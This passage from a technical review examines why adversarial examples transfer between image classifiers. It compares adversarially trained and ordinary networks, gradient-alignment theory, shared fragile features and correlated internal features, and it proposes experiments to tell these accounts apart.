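Awad and colleagues compared networks trained with and without adversarial training, using each kind as both sources and targets. They adversarially trained 29 convolutional networks and seven ViTs, 36 architectures in total, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. To save computation, they used a method that processes each batch of images four times and updates both the weights and the adversarial perturbation from the same gradient calculation.

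Under a white-box attack of 20 PGD steps with a budget of 2/255, the 36 networks still classified between 20% and 41% of the 50,000 validation images correctly. With a budget of 5/255, none exceeded 13%. MIG, an attack that averages gradients over 20 brightness levels, was usually weaker than PGD as a white-box attack. However, it transferred better in a preliminary test on five networks, so the main transfer experiment used MIG.

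That experiment used a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 images, two from each class. Four small architectures served as sources and eight larger ones as targets, so each row of the table averages 32 pairs. Each architecture had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The fooling rate is again the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the targets.

| Source | Target | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Fooling rate (%) |
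|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58.6 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3 | 26.6 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 48.1 | 25.2 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 13.2 | 79.7 |

Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks better sources. The advantage is about eight points against ordinarily trained targets, and it appears for all four source architectures. The adversarially trained source was stronger in 27 of the 32 pairs. In three of the five exceptions, the source and target came from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinarily trained network from that family.

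Against adversarially trained targets, the trained source won in all 32 pairs, and the fooling rate more than tripled. Family still mattered among these networks. Attacks from convolutional sources left convolutional targets with an accuracy of 9.0% and the ViT with 19.3%. Attacks from the small ViT left the convolutional targets with 23.8% and the larger ViT with 6.9%. (The paper's text gives 11.95% for the two ViTs, but its full table gives 6.90%.)

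In these results, how vulnerable a target looks depends heavily on the mix of sources. With only ordinary sources, the average fooling rate is 25% for adversarially trained targets and 59% for ordinary ones. With only adversarially trained sources, it is 80% for adversarially trained targets and 67% for ordinary ones. On these averages, both kinds of target would look equally vulnerable if about 72% of the sources were adversarially trained. Few public collections come close to that share, so adversarially trained networks will look very hard to fool in a typical matrix.

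Awad and colleagues trained the robust networks themselves but downloaded the ordinary ones from TensorFlow's model zoo, so the two groups also differ in other parts of the training recipe, a problem RobustART was designed to avoid. For example, they trained their robust convolutional networks with no data augmentation beyond the adversarial changes. Training ordinary networks with the same settings would show how much of the eight-point advantage comes from adversarial training itself. Such details are less likely to explain the much larger differences between the two kinds of target.

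### Robust networks attacking one another

The second ARES-Bench heatmap covers 19 adversarially trained networks: eight ResNets (two of them widened), three ConvNeXts, two ViTs, three XCiTs and three Swins. Liu and colleagues trained 12 of them with perturbations of up to 4/255 and took the other seven from earlier projects. They used the same VMI-FGSM attack at 8/255 as for the heatmap of ordinary networks.

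Adversarially trained networks that resisted white-box attacks better also tended to resist transferred attacks better. Their white-box accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 30.9% for one of the ResNet-50s to 62.3% for Swin-L. The hardest transfer targets were the ConvNeXts among the convolutional networks and the Swins among the transformers, which matches the white-box order. Among the networks trained without adversarial training, the ViTs were the hardest targets, so adversarial training changes which designs resist transferred attacks best.

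Clean accuracy could account for part of this pattern. Across the 19 networks, it has a rank correlation of 0.96 with white-box robustness, so the heatmap cannot separate their effects. Errors on unaltered images may also affect the heatmap. The least robust ResNet-50 mislabels 36.6% of images before any attack, while Swin-L mislabels 20.3%.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a small check that avoids this problem. They ran PGD at 4/255 on four adversarially trained networks, using 500 images that every network in the comparison classified correctly. The table compares how often each of the four was fooled by a white-box attack and by attacks made on the other three.

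| Target | White-box fooling rate (%) | Mean transfer fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 7.1 |
| Swin-B | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B | 42.0 | 9.8 |

The most robust network is again the hardest transfer target, and the least robust is the easiest. Four networks are too few to establish a general rule, but errors on clean images do not affect this result.

The transfer rates are also far below the 80% that Awad and colleagues found between adversarially trained networks. The attack budgets probably explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used 4/255, while Awad and colleagues used 16/255, eight times the budget their networks were trained to resist. Robust networks can share serious weaknesses at large budgets and still resist small perturbations crafted on one another well.

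### Do larger changes explain the strength of robust sources?

A robust source needs a larger change before it mislabels an image, and larger changes fool more targets. In the experiments above, all sources had the same limit per colour value, but the attacks may not have used it equally. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels each. A colour value that moves in the same direction every time ends up 16 levels from the original, while one that moves the opposite way on three of the steps ends up 6.4 levels away. If gradients change direction less often in robust networks, attacks on those networks will produce larger changes under the same limit. Comparing the distortion of images from each source would test this.

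Transfer rates depend on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, according to Wang and colleagues, while PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three of the same targets 6.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that high untargeted rates at this budget can reflect general damage to the image. At 4/255, adversarial examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, and attacks in the other direction succeeded on 0.4%. These results don't isolate the effect of the budget, because the adversarially trained source is a Swin-B at 16/255 and a ResNet-50 at 4/255.

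General damage to the images cannot explain the targeted results of Springer and colleagues. A change that only made images harder to recognise would rarely produce one particular label out of 999 wrong ones, yet the slightly robust ResNet-50 did so on 72.6% of images for the convolutional targets. If the size of the change were the main cause, source strength should also have kept rising with robustness, but with the logit loss it fell after 0.1. For targeted attacks, at least, slightly robust networks seem to provide better directions, in addition to any larger changes.

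It is still unclear whether the directions of untargeted attacks also improve up to a peak as the training budget increases. Applying Maho and colleagues' distortion score to ResNet-50s with different training budgets could help to settle this, because the score rates only the direction of a change.

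## Theories of why some networks are strong sources or weak targets

An attack raises the loss of its source network. Whether it transfers depends on how the same change to the image affects the target's loss. For a small, one-step attack, the gradients of the two networks approximately determine this effect.

### The first-order account

Let gₛ be the gradient of the source's loss at the original image and gₜ the gradient of the target's loss. An FGSM attack on the source changes the image by ε · sign(gₛ). If the change is small, the target's loss rises by about the dot product of that change with the target's own gradient:

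increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · gₜ · sign(gₛ) ≤ ε · (sum of the absolute values of gₜ)

The upper limit is the white-box result, which the attack reaches when every sign in the source's gradient matches the target's.

Suppose an image has only three inputs, the target's gradient is (3, −1, 2), the signs of the source's gradient are (+, −, −) and ε = 0.1. The first two signs match and the third does not, so the target's loss rises by 0.1 × (3 + 1 − 2) = 0.2. A white-box attack would raise it by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.6, three times as much.

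This formula predicts that a network with large gradients should be an easy target for all sources, because the size of the target's gradient affects every cell in its column of the transfer matrix. The size of the source's gradient has no effect, because the attack uses only the gradient's signs. Alignment depends on both networks, so families of networks whose gradients point in similar directions should form blocks of high transfer. A source can have a strong row only if its gradient aligns with those of many targets.

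An attack can raise the loss without changing the label. The label changes only when the attack closes the margin, which is the target's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other. Suppose the target's margin is 0.3 and shrinks at the rates given above. A white-box attack closes it at ε = 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, while the transferred attack needs ε = 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. A target can therefore be hard to fool because its gradient is small, its margin is large, or its gradient points in a different direction from the source's.

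The 2016 study of five networks found that attacks can transfer between networks with almost orthogonal gradients, and the formula helps explain how. For an image with 150,528 inputs, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√150,528 = 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 is close to zero, but it is about 19 times the typical value for random directions.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

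*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this account for several kinds of budget. If the budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to ε, the target's loss rises by ε times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the source's and target's gradients.

A third proposed factor is the variability of the source's loss surface, which is the variance of the loss at a given image across copies of the source trained on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If this variance is high, an attack may exploit a weakness that only one trained copy has.

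Demontis and colleagues tested all three factors on small classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier, mostly by varying the penalty on large weights. They trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated the experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

For all five types of classifier that gradient attacks can handle, the simple version had smaller gradients, was harder to fool with a white-box attack, and was the better source. Each comparison has a p-value below 0.01, which with ten repetitions requires the same result every time. Attacks from sources with more variable losses transferred less well. Alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under transfer to its error under a white-box attack, as the formula predicts. A second experiment,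 on software that detects malicious Android apps, confirmed the main findings.

Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their results, the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Gradient size can mislead partly because multiplying all of a network's raw scores by ten changes its loss gradient but none of its predicted labels. The margin divided by the size of its gradient stays the same, since both grow tenfold. Comparisons of ViTs and ResNets as targets should therefore use that ratio instead of the loss gradient alone.

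#### How training changes a source

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured alignment and smoothness together. A network is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the image changes, so the attack direction found at the original image remains useful further away. They used many different methods to train ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked them with PGD.

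The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 sources and a VGG-16 target at a budget of 8/255.

| Training of the source | Cosine between source and target gradients | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 93.2 |
| Penalty on the gradients of the raw scores | 0.185 | 91.3 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 0.196 | 94.1 |
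| SAM and the raw-score penalty | 0.219 | 96.6 |

SAM, which optimises for weights whose neighbours also give a low training loss, improved both alignment and transfer. Penalising the loss gradient raised the fooling rate by 22 points but left alignment almost unchanged, so alignment at the original image is not enough to explain why an attack with many steps succeeds.

Across all the training methods, the fooling rate correlated with alignment at 0.59 to 0.92 and with smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77, depending on the target and budget. Together, the two factors accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in the fooling rate. The source's accuracy correlated only weakly with the fooling rate, at −0.26 to 0.29.

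Smoothness generally mattered more at larger perturbation budgets. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between smoothness and the fooling rate rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation for alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.76. This fits the first-order account, which should become less accurate as the change to the image grows.

Zhang and colleagues use the same two factors, smoothness and alignment, to explain why slightly robust networks are the best sources. As the perturbation budget in adversarial training increases, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while alignment with ordinary targets keeps falling. Transfer should therefore rise and then fall.

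Their results partly conflict with the advice from Demontis and colleagues to choose the simplest, most regularised source. On CIFAR-10, penalising the loss gradient gave smoother networks than SAM did, but the SAM networks were better sources in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On ImageNette, the SAM networks were worse in 11 of 12.

Each of these correlations covers one target and sources that share an architecture. They are good evidence about how training affects a source, but they cannot show why a VGG differs from a ResNet.

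Two other studies support parts of this account. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) trained a source to agree more closely with another network. This flattened the source's loss surface, shrank its gradients and improved transfer. *TRS* (2021) proved upper and lower bounds on transfer and found that the gap between them narrows as the networks become smoother. Transfer between smooth networks therefore depends more closely on how well their gradients align, and smoothing can reduce transfer if the gradients point in different directions.

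### Shared fragile features

The gradient account does not explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the alignment to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.

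Some features help predict the label on ordinary images but are not robust, meaning that a small change to the image can make them indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks use these non-robust features along with robust ones. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that alters them in one network will affect the others.

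To test whether fragile features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then relabelled the image to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
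|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, wrong label fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. In the last row, every robust feature points to the wrong class because all dog images, for example, have the same wrong label. The networks still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so they must have learned something from the small changes that also holds for ordinary images.

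In a further test, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered with a ResNet-50 and given the fixed wrong labels. The architectures that learned more from this training set were also easier to fool with adversarial images made on a ResNet-50. One would expect this if transfer depended on how readily an architecture picks up the ResNet-50's fragile features.

The test covers only one source, so it gives five cells of a single row. It could be extended to a whole matrix by making a training set from each source and training every architecture on every set. The idea of shared features would gain support if an architecture learned well only from sets made with related architectures. An architecture that learned well from every set might just learn well in general.

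Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer. Networks trained on those changes did not learn to classify ordinary images well. This result supports the link between transfer and useful features, but it also shows that adversarial changes can fool a network without exploiting useful features.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt to keep mainly the features that a single network used. Accuracy was low when the features came from another ordinary network and higher when they came from a robust one, so fragile features seem to be less widely shared than robust ones. This would help explain why slightly robust networks are good sources, but it fits poorly with the view that fragile features account for all transfer.

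### Correlated internal features

Networks can also compute similar things internally despite having very different weights. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical convolutional networks on handwritten digits and controlled how far apart their weights ended up. That distance had no relation to how well attacks transferred. The activations in a late layer remained almost linearly related in every case, with an average correlation of around 0.975. (The paper prints "< 0.975", but the argument suggests that ">" was intended.)

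They then added a term to the training loss that penalised this correlation. Transfer within each pair fell considerably, though less at larger perturbation budgets, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Because the experiment changed the correlation deliberately, it is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing networks. But it used small networks on an easy task, and the penalty may have changed other properties, such as gradient alignment.

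*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a possible mechanism. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one also changes others. In artificial settings, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as two models' arrangements of overlapping features became more alike. The paper proves that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

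#### Attacks on images and attacks on activations

Similar internal features do not have to be stored in the same place. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show what follows from this with two networks that give identical outputs for every image. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations and w the weights that turn them into an output. The second transforms the activations with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

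activations Q⁻¹φ(x), weights Qᵀw, output (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to the image affects both networks' outputs equally, so attacks on images transfer perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the activations, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. For example, if the first network stores its evidence in unit 1 and the second stores the same evidence in unit 2, an attack that alters only unit 1 does not change the second network's output.

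If Q is a random rotation, the attack on activations is as likely to push the second output the right way as the wrong way. The average size of its effect is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first network, where H is the number of activations. With 512 activations, this is 3.5%.

The researchers also tested ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights. They computed a single change meant to push 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class into another class. The change worked about as well on other networks as on those used to make it when applied to the images, but it transferred far less well when applied to activations. Activation changes transferred with some success only at layer 1, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. Computing the change on up to seven networks at once did not help.

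The changes to the images may have been large, since the smallest limit was 0.25, or about 64/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the contrast between images and activations than for how well attacks transfer at ordinary perturbation limits.

Gupta and colleagues also found that attacks on activations did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one language model, whose activations were nearly identical.

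This result suggests why CKA predicted transfer poorly for Klause and Bunzel. A rotation leaves CKA unchanged, but another choice of Q, such as one that stretches some activations more than others, can lower it. Two networks can then have a low CKA even though every attack on images transfers perfectly between them. The result does not explain why one cell in a transfer matrix is higher than another, because every cell comes from an attack on images.

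### Testing the accounts against the matrices

A theory predicts a pattern if measurements made before any transfer test would show where to expect it. Many explanations for individual networks were proposed only after the transfer matrices had been computed. The table compares the theories on three patterns.

| Pattern | Gradients | Shared fragile features | Correlated internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
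| Strong VGG and ConvNeXt rows | Could predict from alignment and smoothness | Describes afterwards | Describes afterwards |
| Hard ViT columns | Could predict from gradient size, margin and alignment | Describes afterwards | Describes afterwards |
| Asymmetric pairs | Predicts | Allows but does not predict | Cannot explain alone |

#### Strong rows

The gradient account predicts that VGGs and ConvNeXts will be strong sources if their gradients align with those of many other networks or if their loss surfaces are smooth. The features account would attribute their strength as sources to features they share with many other networks. Neither account predicts that these two families in particular will be strong sources.

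VGGs were the strongest sources in the 2018 matrix but the weakest in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, which used batch normalization and a smaller perturbation budget. If only the features a network learns determined its strength as a source, batch normalization would have to explain the reversal, because the budget does not change the network. Under the gradient account, the budget could also matter. If VGGs were smooth but poorly aligned with other networks, their rank would rise with the budget. Attacking VGGs with and without batch normalization at both budgets would show which explanation is right.

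ConvNeXts are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that distorting the training data weakened their source models, in some cases drastically. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, cut the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 71.4% to 15.7% at its strongest setting. Developers normally train ConvNeXts with CutMix and similar methods, yet ConvNeXts were the strongest sources in ARES-Bench. Either their architecture more than makes up for the training, or the effect is smaller on the full ImageNet.

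#### Hard columns

In Mahmood and colleagues' table, adversarial examples made on either of the two ViTs with 224-pixel inputs fooled the other about 90% of the time, but examples made on convolutional networks rarely fooled either. This points to poor alignment between ViTs and convolutional networks rather than small gradients, because small gradients would make ViTs hard targets for every source, including other ViTs.

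Gradient alignment cannot fully explain these differences, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, yet attacks from ViTs fooled convolutional networks about twice as often as the reverse. ViTs may have smaller gradients relative to their margins, or smoother loss surfaces that make them better sources. Measuring both properties would show which matters more.

Proponents of the features account can argue that ViTs and convolutional networks rely on different fragile features. To make this a prediction, researchers would first have to show that ViTs learn little from mislabelled images made with a ResNet, and then test how well the ResNet's attacks transfer to ViTs.

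#### Asymmetric pairs

In Wu and colleagues' I-FGSM results, adversarial images made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. They point out that similarity cannot explain this gap because it is symmetric. The same objection applies to correlated features, since correlation is also symmetric.

The gradient account predicts asymmetry. With a budget on straight-line distance, the cosine between the two gradients is the same in both directions, so the increases in loss are proportional to the lengths of the targets' gradients. FGSM can be asymmetric even when the absolute values of the two gradients have the same sum. If the source in the first example has the gradient (1, −4, −1), its absolute values add up to 6, as the target's do. An attack from the target back to the source uses the signs (+, −, +) and raises the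 loss by 0.1 × (1 + 4 − 1) = 0.4, twice as much as the attack in the other direction.

If gradient length caused all the asymmetry, then for any three networks A, B and C, multiplying the increases in loss for A to B, B to C and C to A would give the same product as multiplying those for A to C, C to B and B to A, because each target's gradient length appears once in each product.

The FGSM table from Wu and colleagues fits this pattern fairly closely, although fooling rates are only a rough substitute for increases in loss. The networks in the table form eight trios of one ResNet, one VGG and one DenseNet. In all eight, the two products, calculated here from the published rates, differ by a factor of 1.6 or less. For the DenseNet–VGG pairs, the rates in the two directions differ by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5. One number per network thus seems to account for most of the asymmetry.

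That number could reflect the roughness of a network's loss surface rather than the length of its gradient. A rough surface would make the network a poor source for every target, and this effect would also cancel out over a loop. Wu and colleagues reduce such roughness by averaging over noisy copies of the image. In a separate test, such averaging brought the source's gradient closer to the target's. It raised the fooling rate of DenseNet-121's attacks on VGG-13 from 62.2% to 82.2%, and that of VGG-13's attacks on DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2%. The gap between the two directions only narrowed from 38 points to 33, and between ResNet-152 and VGG-19 it widened from 26 points to 31. The kind of roughness that averaging removes therefore explains little of the asymmetry.

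### Measurements that would separate the accounts

These accounts can overlap. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights on the inputs, so two models that rely on the same features have aligned gradients. Shared features may therefore be why gradients align.

A useful test would be to predict the whole transfer matrix from each network's margin and gradients, measured on the same images before any attack. The prediction should work well for FGSM with a very small budget. If it failed there, either the first-order account would be wrong or the measurements would be poor. If it failed only at larger budgets, the missing factor would more likely be smoothness.

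Researchers could then add the mislabelled-data test for every source and architecture. If its results improved the prediction for pairs with equal alignment, shared features would matter in a way that gradients at the original image do not capture. Researchers could also test internal features by repeating Wiedeman and Wang's experiment on ImageNet networks and measuring gradients before and after. If transfer fell no more than the loss of alignment predicted, correlated features would probably affect transfer through the gradients. A larger fall would suggest a separate effect.
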